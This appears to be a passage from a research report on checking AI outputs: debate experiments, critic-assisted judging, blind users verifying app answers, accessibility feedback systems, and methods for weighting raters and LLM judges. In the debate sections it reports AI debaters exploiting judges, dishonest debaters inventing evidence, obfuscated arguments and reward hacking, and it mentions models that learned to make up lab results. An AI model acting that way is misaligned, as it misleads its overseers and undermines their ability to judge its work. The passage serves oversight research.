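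Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with participants who answered questions about stories they couldn't see. The debaters could read the stories and quote from them, and software marked each quotation that exactly matched the text. For comparison, the participants also questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

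*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar comparison using claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of their participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

| Study | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with a single adviser | Accuracy with debate |
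|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 61% before the adviser, 63% before debate | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% before the adviser, 41% before debate | 49% | 58% |

Debate did better than a single adviser in all three studies, but the result from Carro and colleagues is weaker than it looks. People began below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that only left them unsure would have raised their accuracy. If the group had 92 people, as the percentages suggest, 58% is not clearly better than chance. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase from 51% to 58% on those questions was far from statistically significant.

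Khan and colleagues had stronger results, probably in part because of the marked quotations. They warn that without these, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell. They had also trained their 21 judges and selected them for consistent, well-explained judgements. Letting the judges question the debaters didn't improve accuracy. The most common reason for a mistake was that the debater with the right answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

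In tests with language models as judges, the researchers also selected the most persuasive of up to 16 versions of each argument. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate. This is some evidence for the asymmetry, although the researchers chose among finished arguments rather than training the debaters.

### Debate as a source of rewards

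Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate can help a weaker judge produce better labels for training a stronger model. One model proposed an answer and defended it, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a smaller model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge saw the same answer and defence but no critique. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. Because the judges were language models, the study doesn't show how well people would do.

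The table reports macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. For a sample of the judge's correct verdicts, the last two columns show how often it had checked the answer for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
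| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, it reduced the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 points. The critic in these pairs was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairs are too few to show which of these differences mattered more, or to separate them from differences in general ability. Simpler instructions to the judge also cut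 the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points.

The critic's opening message produced nearly all the benefit, so a developer could ask for one independent critique instead of running a full debate.

Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on these labels. Carro and colleagues cite recent work that used debate in training, with mixed results. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate reduced reward hacking compared with an ordinary AI judge. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that debate improved mathematical accuracy, but that debaters learned to exploit the judge.

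### When debate fails

Debate helps the judge little when he already has all the evidence and the debaters can't evaluate it better than he can. Carro and colleagues report that in earlier work, short debates did not improve people's accuracy on difficult reading questions, and debate did not consistently beat answering directly when nothing was hidden from the judge. In their own tests with model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

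Some judges may also be no easier to persuade of the truth than of a falsehood. Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth made assistants more persuasive only when the person was already very confident. Their assistants had no opponent, so this doesn't refute the case for debate, but it suggests that any advantage for the truth in a debate has to come from the opponent's objections.

Those objections may be impossible to state clearly. An obfuscated argument is persuasive but too hard for the judge to evaluate. Suppose a debater gives a 100-step proof with one false step, and the opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the false step. A judge who can check only one step, chosen at random, has a 1% chance of finding the error.

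The usual comparison also makes debate look better than it should, because the alternative is an adviser who has to defend a wrong answer half the time, and most chatbots are much more reliable than that. Khan and colleagues report that a language model with the full story chose the right answer 92.5% of the time, while people judging debates were right 88% of the time, so a user might have done better by trusting such a model. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using a method like debate did better than people who consulted a current model that chose its own answer. Debate could still be useful if a model had a reason to mislead users, but testing this requires a model that is actually trying to mislead them.

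### Checking a translation without reading it

A user who can't read the output needs an aid that converts it into something they can judge. An English-speaking doctor who uses a chatbot to translate instructions for a Spanish-speaking patient is one example.

The chatbot could translate the Spanish back into English, a method called back-translation. If "do not take with ibuprofen" comes back as "take with ibuprofen", the doctor knows one of the two translations is wrong, but not which one. But back-translation can hide an error. The eBay system's "cerradura", the wrong word for a bicycle lock, would come back as "lock", so the English reader would see nothing wrong.

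Automatic quality estimation takes less effort to use. A model predicts the quality of a translation without needing a human translation for comparison. But the doctor sees only a score, and a score of 0.82 doesn't help him much unless he knows how often translations with that score contain a dangerous error. Dropping the word "not" can reverse an instruction but may barely change the score of a long text.

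A system could also answer the same questions from both texts, such as how many tablets the patient should take or what she should avoid. If the English gives two tablets and the Spanish gives three, the doctor knows which line to ask an interpreter about. He can also choose the questions, since he knows which details matter medically. The method misses any detail nobody asks about, and it fails if the model answering the questions misunderstands the Spanish in the same way as the model that wrote it.

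The Lojban questions in the search experiment tested a similar situation with real people, almost none of whom had learned an invented language. Looking up both candidate words in a dictionary could settle a vocabulary question but is less useful for grammar. GPT-4's advice was weakest on the Lojban questions. Experts judged only four of the 18 research questions it wrote about its three wrong Lojban answers likely to help a non-expert, compared with ten of 18 for surgery.

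### What a check costs

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often it corrects a wrong answer, how often it turns the user against a right one, and how much effort it takes. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that checking corrects it, e the chance that checking makes the user reject a right answer, L the loss from a mistake and c the cost of checking. Compared with simply accepting the answer, the user gains

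L × (pd − (1 − p)e) − c

In the conversation experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the model was wrong 25% of the time (p). People corrected 38% of its wrong answers (d), but the overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right ones (e). Checking therefore added about 9 percentage points of accuracy (pd) and removed about 13 ((1 − p)e), which explains why people scored four points below the model. Checking would not have been worthwhile even if it had taken no time.

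In the search experiment, the model was right 75% of the time and participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Checking perfectly would therefore have earned them an average of $3.75 more per question than accepting the model's answers. The researchers paid $17.50 per question for about 20 minutes' work, so it isn't surprising that few people chose to put in the effort of searching for longer.

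A developer can lower c by giving the user something small to verify, such as a marked quotation, one concrete objection or an example that she can try. An aid that is harder to check than the answer will probably just encourage her to trust the answer. For example, a page of references that she doesn't open leaves d at zero but may still make p seem smaller.

It also matters whether people try a problem before they see the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues found that people and AI systems did worse together when the system answered first. A product could ask the business owner what he expects clause nine to do before showing him the draft. This is reasonable for a contract he is about to sign, but it would be annoying for every email and shopping list.

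## Feedback from users with disabilities

A disability may stop users from perceiving the material that would reveal an error, or make it hard for them to operate the buttons, forms or microphone that send their feedback to the developer. A blind man who asks an app to read a medicine bottle can easily press a feedback button that his screen reader announces, but he can't compare the answer with the label, so he needs another source of evidence. A woman with paralysis who types with her eyes can see at once that the wrong word has appeared, but every extra keystroke takes effort, so she needs a way to report the error with almost no work.

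Some people face both barriers. A blind person with a tremor may be unable to see the label and may find typing a complaint tiring.

### How blind people check an app's answers

*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 26 blind people who regularly use apps such as Seeing AI and Be My AI. These apps read out the text in a user's photo or describe what it shows.

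Touch is often enough to identify an object. One app described a packet as possibly an ice pop or an ice cream bar, but the participant could feel that it was corn on the cob wrapped in cellophane. Another participant rejected an app's answer about the colour of a shirt because they recognised the material.

Users can use context to catch errors that produce nonsense, such as a web address ending in "dot corn", but errors that make sense are harder to catch. For one participant, Seeing AI read a paperwork deadline of "10/01" as October 1st when it meant January 10th. The same participant found that the app read out the questions on a form without mentioning the blank spaces for the answers, an omission users can't report if nothing suggests that the spaces exist.

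The best checks test the fact independently of the app's description. One participant asked Be My AI for the extension number of a work phone, then called it and reached the school counsellor. The same person doubted the app's description of a vending machine in the staff room, because other schools had not had one. A colleague confirmed that the machine was there, so users can also be wrong to doubt the app.

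When accuracy mattered most, participants asked sighted people they trusted. This takes time and can expose private information, and some services charge for it. Comparing apps avoids some of these problems but may not show which answer is correct. When one participant photographed a room, two apps disagreed about whether an object was a clock or a hat.

Participants also couldn't always tell whether an error came from the app or from their photo, which affects what a developer should learn from a complaint. If the photo cuts off the label, the model should ask for another one. Training it to name the product from the original photo would teach it to guess, much as clinicians' edits taught models to make up lab results they had not been given.

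### How many errors they find

Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, measured how often blind and low-vision people can tell whether a recognition app has identified a product correctly. They gave 12 participants 15 groceries, including Coca-Cola, Diet Coke, oregano and dill, and told them which products were in the set. Working at home, the participants photographed each product twice with the app and judged whether its answer was right.

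The app was right 76% of the time. Participants caught an average of 49% of its errors, so they accepted about 51% of its wrong answers, compared with roughly 96% of its correct ones. By Bayes' rule, their approval raised the chance that an answer was correct from 76% to about 86%, and a rejection lowered it to about 21%. These figures are approximate because the paper's average counts don't quite add up to 30 trials.

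An approval multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.9, compared with 1.09 when members of the public judged GPT-3's medical answers. The higher figure is plausible because a person holding a tin has independent evidence of its contents. It may be lower in everyday use, where people aren't looking for errors and don't have a list of 15 possible products.

Participants' confidence was little help in finding the errors they missed. They were certain or very certain in 90% of the trials where they accepted a correct answer and 84% of those where they accepted a wrong one. They also did not improve with practice, catching 51% of errors on the first attempt and 46% on the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even so, eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

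Comparing products sometimes revealed an error. One participant had two cans of flavoured water and noticed a mistake only when the app labelled both apricot. Another knew that chicken broth would feel more liquid than diced tomatoes. An app could use such knowledge by asking a question whose answer differs between its leading candidates, as APEL does with database queries. "Does it slosh when you shake it?" would help distinguish broth from tomatoes. No such question distinguishes Coca-Cola from Diet Coke, so the app would have to ask for a photo of the barcode or another side of the can.

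### Comparing several models' descriptions

Running a photo through several apps and remembering all the answers is hard work, especially with a screen reader, which presents text in sequence. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a system that makes the comparison for the user. It prompts GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe an image three times each. Another model then combines the nine descriptions into one text that includes the alternatives, such as "a marble or glass top", and summarizes where the models' descriptions match and differ.

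Fifteen blind and low-vision people used the system to look for unreliable claims about nine difficult images. A claim counted as unreliable if it was probably false, impossible to verify from the image, or a matter of opinion. For each image, participants had up to four minutes with a single description, a list of all nine descriptions, or the combined text and summary. The false alarms in the table are claims that participants wrongly flagged as false or unverifiable.

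| What participants received | Claims flagged per image | Correct flags | False alarms | Perceived reliability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Combined text and summary | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined text and summary as with a single description. The share of false alarms fell from 22% to 13%, so they were not just more suspicious of everything.

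The multiple also overstates how much better participants became at finding errors. Nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one, and the researchers did not report what share of the mistakes they found. A user who receives only one description needs to know which of its claims are wrong, and might not care about errors in the other eight.

The fall in perceived reliability is similarly hard to interpret, because Chen, Iyer and Pavel chose images likely to cause disagreement, for which greater caution was appropriate. Testing whether the system helps people trust descriptions the right amount would also require easy images, on which their trust should stay high.

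When participants had several descriptions, they flagged nearly all the claims they did because of inconsistencies between the descriptions. This led to some mistakes. One person doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some models had mentioned it. A description can omit a detail without contradicting it, so a summary should separate omissions from contradictions, as the study's summary did.

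Agreement can mislead people too. One participant felt "pretty secure" about claims on which all the models agreed, but models can share an error, especially when they work from the same photo. Suppose glare makes a 6 on a medicine label look like an 8 in 5% of photos, and every model reads it as an 8. On the other photos, each model independently has a 90% chance of reading the number correctly, and wrong readings almost never match. One model alone would be wrong 14.5% of the time. When three models agree, they would still be wrong about 7% of the time.

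Adding models would not remove the shared error. If ten models all agreed, the chance of error would rise to about 13%, because ten models often disagree on a good photo but always agree on a misleading one. Taking the majority answer would avoid this increase but would still be wrong on the 5% of photos that mislead every model. Taking a new photo without the glare would help more than asking another model about the old one.

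### Describing an object that someone wants to change

A description can be accurate and still leave out what the user needs. Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Being Accurate*, studied this problem in 3D modelling, where a designer edits the shape of an object on a screen. Kim, who is blind, first worked with 12 sighted people to learn how they describe 3D models. The researchers turned these descriptions into scripts, which sighted assistants acting as an AI system read to ten blind and low-vision people.

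Participants could ask questions before making a clay copy of the model. They then requested one change to the design. The scripts contained no invented facts and described most features in several ways. The study therefore tested whether good descriptions are enough, without the errors of current AI systems.

All ten participants found the opening descriptions overwhelming, yet nearly all wanted more detail. Six were unsure what change to request because they realised they didn't know what the 3D model already contained. One wanted to add claws to a dragon because his clay copy had none, but he didn't know whether the original had them. Kim and colleagues call this the use-to-editing gap, meaning that a person can understand a model's general shape without knowing enough to alter it.

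They divide the failures of a description into four types:

- **Accuracy:** the description contains a false statement.
- **Completeness:** it leaves out a feature that the user needs to know about.
- **Expression:** it is correct, but the user cannot turn its wording into the right shape.
- **Navigation:** the system has the information, but the user doesn't know what to ask to obtain it.

A thumbs-up collected right after the description would probably not reveal several of these gaps. Two participants rated their confidence at 7 out of 7 for both their models, but a sighted researcher gave all four clay copies the lowest score in the study. The copies are an imperfect measure, because sculpting takes skill and only one person scored them. Still, when participants requested changes, they revealed gaps they had not noticed while listening. A developer would therefore learn more by asking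 for feedback after the user has tried to use the description.

Some participants tested their understanding by proposing their own description of a feature. Kim and colleagues suggest that systems should encourage this by describing the same feature in several ways, so that an inconsistency can reveal an error. This is a sensible check on the user's understanding, but a weaker check on the facts if one model writes every description, since it may repeat the same mistake in each.

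The researchers conclude that language alone is unlikely to be enough for accessible 3D modelling. This suggests giving users something to touch, such as a 3D print of the design, before asking them whether it is right.

### Teaching a recogniser with one's own photos

General recognition apps often fail on products that are rare in their training data. One participant in the study by Alharbi and colleagues lived next to a Mexican grocery shop and could not get Seeing AI to recognise the shop's products. A teachable recogniser lets users add such objects themselves. The user takes several photos of an object and names it, and the system trains an existing image model to connect the photos with the name.

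These photos are demonstrations, and the user may know the right label without being able to tell whether a photo shows the object. A blind cook can say which jar contains oregano because she filled it, but she may have photographed only the lid. If two drinks cans feel the same, she also needs another source for the label, such as the barcode or a shop assistant. She could then mark one can with a rubber band before taking the training photos.

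Photos taken by blind people can be used to train a useful object recogniser. For their experiment, Hong and Kacorri built a product-recognition app from 3,375 photos, 225 of each product, that nine blind people had taken in an earlier study. The app was 76% accurate when other blind and low-vision people used it at home. To reduce misleading guesses, it answered "Don't know" when its confidence was below 0.4 or spread too widely across the products. More than half the time, participants responded by turning the object to show a different side, which is also a good way to vary training photos.

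*Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* (Hong, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem of unusable training photos by giving blind users descriptors, short pieces of information for assessing the photos. Useful descriptors might include whether a photo is blurred, whether the object is fully in the frame and whether the background is cluttered. Hong and Kacorri say researchers still need to find out how well such descriptors help users identify errors.

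A system could also train on all but one of the oregano photos, then test whether it recognises oregano in the one left out. A failure might mean that the photo shows only the cook's sleeve. But if she took every photo on the same blue tablecloth, the system could pass by recognising the tablecloth instead. Asking her for one test photo in another room would help catch this.

The wording of camera guidance also matters. Seeing AI announces which edges of a document are visible, such as "left edge visible", so participants in the interviews had to work out which way to move the phone. They preferred to be told where to move it, as a sighted assistant would tell them, with instructions such as "move the phone a little to the right".

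### Learning to type from backspaces

Some users can see an error but have difficulty typing. *X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a typing system for them that learns from backspaces. The user looks at the word she wants, and the system guesses which word it is from webcam images of her eyes. It records a reward of 0 if she deletes the word and 1 if she keeps it.

A reward model learns to predict this number from the image of the user's eyes and the word that the system selected. X2T combines the prediction with the original typing interface:

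P(word | gaze) ∝ P(no backspace | gaze, word) × P_default(word | gaze)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the system divides each product by the total. In this invented example, the original interface gives "water" the highest probability, but the user has often deleted "water" after looking at the screen in this way.

| Word | Original interface | Predicted chance of no backspace | Product | New probability |
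|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Window | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The system selects a word at random according to the new probabilities. It usually selects "window" but sometimes selects the others, so it keeps learning about them. Before the user starts, the developer can train the reward model on the user's earlier use of the original interface, including what she deleted.

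In the main study, 12 people typed set sentences by looking at one of eight words on a screen. The comparison system calibrated itself once at the start. X2T kept learning, and over 250 selections it was more accurate for ten of the 12 people. Its lead in accuracy grew with use and was smaller for people whose original interface already worked well. X2T could also adapt when someone moved their head or the lighting changed, without interrupting them to recalibrate.

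Gao, Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on recorded handwriting from 60 people and in a pilot with one person who used a brain implant. With only one participant, the pilot could test whether the method can work with implant input, but not how often it would.

Backspaces are good evidence because the user knows which word she meant. The method assumes that she can delete a word without using the interface that is making the errors, that she usually deletes wrong words and that she usually keeps correct ones. Suppose the system selects the right word 80% of the time, and she deletes 90% of the wrong words and 3% of the right ones. A word she keeps is then correct about 97% of the time. If she gets tired and deletes only half of the wrong words, this falls to 89%. A developer should therefore make deletion as easy as possible and might ignore feedback from the end of a long session.

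A blind person using the same interface would also need to hear each word before deciding whether to delete it. Otherwise, the system would count an unnoticed error as a success.

### Learning to control a robot from one button

Controlling a robot arm is harder because the user may have to wait until the end of a long movement to say whether it worked. *ASHA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studies a system that needs only one button press at the end of each attempt, to report success or failure. In the experiment, 12 people used their gaze to control a simulated arm that flipped light switches, opened a shelf door to reach objects or turned a valve.

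Learning all the arm's movements from such sparse feedback would take too long, so the method splits the problem in two.

1. Before the user is involved, the developer trains the arm on many related tasks, such as reaching different switches. The system learns to represent each kind of behaviour with three numbers.
2. The user then controls the arm with her gaze, and the system learns which three numbers her gaze should produce. The pre-trained part turns these into the forces at the arm's seven joints.

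Once the arm succeeds, the system also learns from the earlier failed attempts. Suppose a user wants the left-hand switch, and the arm misses it three times before reaching it. The final position shows which switch she wanted, so the system can work out what the arm should have done on all four attempts and train on the corrected movements.

The system learned useful control in less than ten minutes of use, and most participants succeeded more often with it than with an interface that did not adapt. Participants could use their eyes in different ways. Some looked directly at the target, while others looked at a distant part of the screen or exaggerated their gaze to correct the arm.

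The method assumes that a person keeps trying the same task until it succeeds. If the user gives up on the left switch and chooses the right switch instead, the system will misinterpret her earlier attempts. A "changed my mind" button would help with this. The system may also misinterpret her attempts if she can't see behind the shelf door and mistakenly reports that the arm reached the correct bottle. It may then learn that she wanted the wrong bottle all along. A camera behind the door would help her check.

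### Captions, sign language and simplified text

A Deaf viewer can judge whether captions make sense and stay on screen long enough, but can't compare them with the sound. If a doctor in a video says "fifteen" and the caption reads "fifty", the sentence may still make sense. Deaf and hard of hearing people face the same problem with apps that identify sounds. Alharbi and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which users of these apps checked for false alarms with hearing people they trusted. A developer could instead collect readability ratings from Deaf viewers and compare a sample of captions with transcripts by people who can hear the recording.

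When an AI system produces sign language, the person who can't verify the output may be the hearing developer rather than the user. Hearing people who don't sign might approve smooth movements that mean nothing. A fluent Deaf signer can judge expertly whether an animated figure signs clearly and naturally. She can also judge whether the meaning is right if the source is a written notice in a language she reads well. If the source is speech, she needs an accurate transcript or help from someone who knows both languages.

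People with intellectual disabilities can say which version of a simplified text they find easier or more respectful, and developers can train on those choices. Gao, Johnson and colleagues evaluated DPO, a preference-training method, for personalising simplified German for this group. *German4All* (2025), which presents a model that rewrites German at different reading levels, cites their evaluation.

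A user's preference for a simplified text doesn't show whether the text has kept the original meaning. Suppose a tenant reads in a letter that she may appeal within 30 days unless she has already signed an agreement. Users may prefer a version that leaves out the exception because it is easier to read, even though it would mislead tenants who have signed one.

Readers also differ in what they understand, which is a reason to test comprehension as well as preference. *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (2024) concerns this kind of testing with the texts' intended readers. A developer could ask the tenant what she would do if she disagreed with the letter. If her answer contradicts the simplified text, the wording may be unclear. If it matches the simplified text but contradicts the original, the simplification is wrong. Someone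 who understands the original has to check her answer against it.

How a question is asked can also distort a preference. For instance, readers who aren't sure may always choose the first version. Showing some pairs again in the opposite order would reveal this, and a "both are hard" option would mean readers don't have to endorse a bad text.

### Making feedback easier to give

Participants in the interviews by Alharbi and colleagues wanted to correct their apps, but there was a limit to the effort they would make. One said that giving a rating after a call with a sighted volunteer was no trouble, but that a request after every scan would drive them crazy. Another described having to find the feedback form, then fetch a Bluetooth keyboard because typing on the phone was slow and dictation made mistakes, and wanted to be paid for interviews or surveys instead.

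The effort of giving feedback can make a group almost disappear from the data. Suppose blind people make up 5% of an app's users and give feedback on 2% of answers, while everyone else gives it on 10%. If both groups use the app equally often, only about 1% of the feedback will come from blind users. Asking more often would annoy people who already find responding tiring. It would be better to ask occasionally, let people skip the question and report results separately for each group.

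Dictation is an unreliable way to collect feedback from people who can't see the transcript. Hong and Kacorri cite an earlier experiment in which people without visual cues missed more than half of speech recognition errors. A dictated complaint may therefore differ from what the user meant, and she may not notice when the phone reads it back. It would be safer to let users choose from a short list of reasons, such as "wrong", "something missing", "bad photo" and "not sure". The list should work with a screen reader, a switch or a communication aid, and dictation can remain available for people who want to explain more.

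The questions should match what the person can judge, as in these examples.

| User | Question for the user | Question for another source |
|---|---|---|
| Blind person using an image description | Did it help you find the right bottle? | Does the label read 6 or 8 milligrams? |
| Deaf person watching captions | Did you have time to read them? | Did the doctor say fifteen or fifty? |
| Person with an intellectual disability reading a letter | Which version is easier? | Does it keep the exception? |
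| Person typing by gaze | Is this the word you meant? | Usually none |

It also helps to ask users how they know an output is wrong. If an app calls a packet a bottle and the user answers, "It's wrong because I can feel that it's a box," that is good evidence, and a developer can use the correction. If the user answers, "Another app disagreed," the developer can set the correction aside for checking, because the other app may be the one that is wrong.

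Finally, an app should tell users who make the effort to correct it whether the correction changes only the current answer, their own settings or the model that everyone uses. When one participant told Be My AI that it had given the wrong phone extension, it apologised, and the participant believed that such feedback improves the system. But an apology in a chat does not mean that the developer has stored the correction or will train on it. Another participant asked whether the "hiking pole" in a photo was really a white cane, and Be My AI continued to call it a hiking pole.

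## Weighting users' answers and referring cases to experts

A developer who has stored a user's correction still has to decide how much to trust it. Users who are right more often deserve more weight, and some questions are so hard for nearly all users that only an expert can settle them. The developer has to decide how to weight users and which questions to refer without having gold labels for every output, since those labels would make the users' answers unnecessary.

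### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. It estimates the correct labels and each rater's error rates together, using only the raters' verdicts.

1. Guess the label of each output, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate how often each rater approves wrong outputs and rejects correct ones.
3. Use these error rates and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each output is correct.
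4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Rosa, Ben and Carl each judge the same 800 answers. Assume for simplicity that half of the answers are correct and that each rater is as likely to misjudge a correct answer as a wrong one. All three agree on 430 answers. Rosa disagrees with the other two on 70, Ben on 150 and Carl on another 150.

Rosa's error rate, measured against the majority, is about 9%, and the others' are about 19%. A verdict from Rosa multiplies the odds that her answer is correct by 10.4 (0.9125/0.0875), and a verdict from Ben or Carl multiplies the odds for his by 4.3. When Ben and Carl both disagree with her, their combined factor of 18.8 is still larger than hers. But the method now treats those 70 answers as uncertain, which raises its estimates of Ben's and Carl's error rates. After many rounds, it settles on 5% for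 Rosa and 25% for each of the others.

| Verdicts | Answers | Chance that the majority is right, first round | Chance that the majority is right, final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 430 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Rosa and one other agree | 300 | 91% | 95% |
| Ben and Carl agree against Rosa | 70 | 64% | 32% |

By the end, Rosa's verdict multiplies the odds by 19 and the others' by 3 each, so she outweighs the other two combined (3 × 3 = 9). The method has learned to overrule the majority without any gold labels.

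The method can do this only because it assumes that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) states this assumption when applying the method to AI judges. The method also treats every output as equally hard. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares the method with GLAD, a simpler model that gives each rater one ability score and each item one difficulty score. GLAD suits data in which some items are much harder than others, but it assumes that raters err equally in both directions, so it would poorly describe users who approve nearly everything.

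### When most raters share an error

Now suppose that Rosa is a nurse who judges 100 answers perfectly, while Ben and Carl believe the same myth about a medicine and misjudge the same 20. Measured against the majority vote, Ben and Carl have an error rate of zero and Rosa has one of 20%. The next step therefore gives Ben and Carl more weight than Rosa and treats their judgments as certain to be correct, and further rounds change nothing.

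A better algorithm couldn't fix this using the votes alone, because the votes would look the same if Rosa had been wrong about those 20 answers and the others right. Dropping inconsistent raters improved agreement in the translation study, but it wouldn't help here because Ben and Carl are perfectly consistent.

Independent mistakes are a much smaller problem. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote of nine raters is right about 90% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 is right about 98% of the time.

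Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far a panel of language models falls short of this ideal. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and the gold label was the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of independent votes is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% predicted for independent judges with the same error rates. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of such gaps, even with access to the correct answers.

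Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which the 100 people disagreed. Hard items can also make judges fail together without any common bias. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) makes this point about a panel whose 32 members were all wrong on 38 items in one dataset. Kohli adjusted for difficulty and found that it explained only a small part of the gap on the main dataset. These judges were models, so the figures don't apply directly to patients or shoppers, but the errors of people who have read the same misleading leaflet could be just as closely correlated.

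### Planted questions

A developer can break the tie between Rosa and the others by mixing in some questions whose answers it already knows. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. It similarly recommends using a small trusted set to estimate each judge's accuracy, find shared mistakes and choose a voting method before applying that method to new data.

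Planted questions give a rough estimate of one person's accuracy and a better one for a group. If a user approves 13 of 20 planted wrong answers, her false positive rate is about 65%, give or take 21 points. Pooling many users' responses to the same questions shows which wrong answers nearly everyone approves. The developer can then stop counting users' votes on similar answers and send those answers to experts.

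The questions have to resemble the outputs users normally judge. If the planted mistakes are all misspellings, someone who catches every one may still accept an answer that recommends a dangerous dose. A set of questions can also miss a shared error. If such an error affects 5% of answers, the set needs about 60 randomly chosen questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one example.

Developers sometimes can't plant test answers in a live product. For example, they can't send the woman with weak kidneys a wrong dose to see whether she notices. Paid raters can judge invented cases instead, as long as they know that some answers are tests, but knowing this may make them more suspicious than a patient would be.

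### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Economists have designed payments that, unlike planted questions, don't need an answer key. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes the peer-prediction method that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, in which a rater's pay depends on how well her report predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer.

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and a careful reader's impression of an answer is right 80% of the time. If Rosa thinks an answer is wrong, the chance that Ben thinks so too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, up from 50% before she read it. One version of the method pays her

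log₂(P(Ben's report | Rosa's report) / P(Ben's report))

which is 0.44 points if their reports match and −0.64 if they don't. If Ben is honest, Rosa earns about 0.10 points per answer on average by being honest too. She loses about 0.30 by reporting the opposite of what she thinks and 0.10 by always reporting "correct". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it while everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that raters share the same beliefs about how likely each report is before they read the answer.

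There are other equilibria. If Rosa and Ben both approve everything, their reports always match and each earns 0.44 points per answer, more than four times the reward for honest work. The developer can prevent this by estimating the probabilities from the reports, because a peer who approves everything is then perfectly predictable and predicting him earns nothing. But the raters could still rely on a shared cue that is easier to judge than correctness, such as whether the writing is polished. If they agreed on that 90% of the time, each would earn 0.53 points per answer.

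If a woman with weak kidneys and another patient both sincerely believe that a wrong dose is right, they can approve it honestly and both get paid. A pharmacist who knows the dose is wrong might still earn more by approving it, because she would expect the layperson her answer is compared with to approve it. The method gives people a reason to report what they believe, which helps only if their beliefs contain information about the truth.

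Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) tries to reward knowledge that most people lack. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns

log₂(actual share / average predicted share)

with extra points for accurate predictions. (The average is a geometric mean.) Suppose 40% of people say that a dose is unsafe, while the average prediction was 20%. "Unsafe" earns one point, and "safe", at 60% compared with a predicted 80%, loses 0.42. The minority wins because its answer is more common than people expected.

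Honesty is an equilibrium here because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about others' opinions. Someone who thinks the dose is unsafe expects that view to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, so she expects her true opinion to score well. This result requires a large group with shared prior beliefs. The method also fails to find the truth when hardly anyone knows it. If 5% say "unsafe" and the average prediction was 10%, those who gave the correct answer lose a point and those who gave the plausible but false one gain a little.

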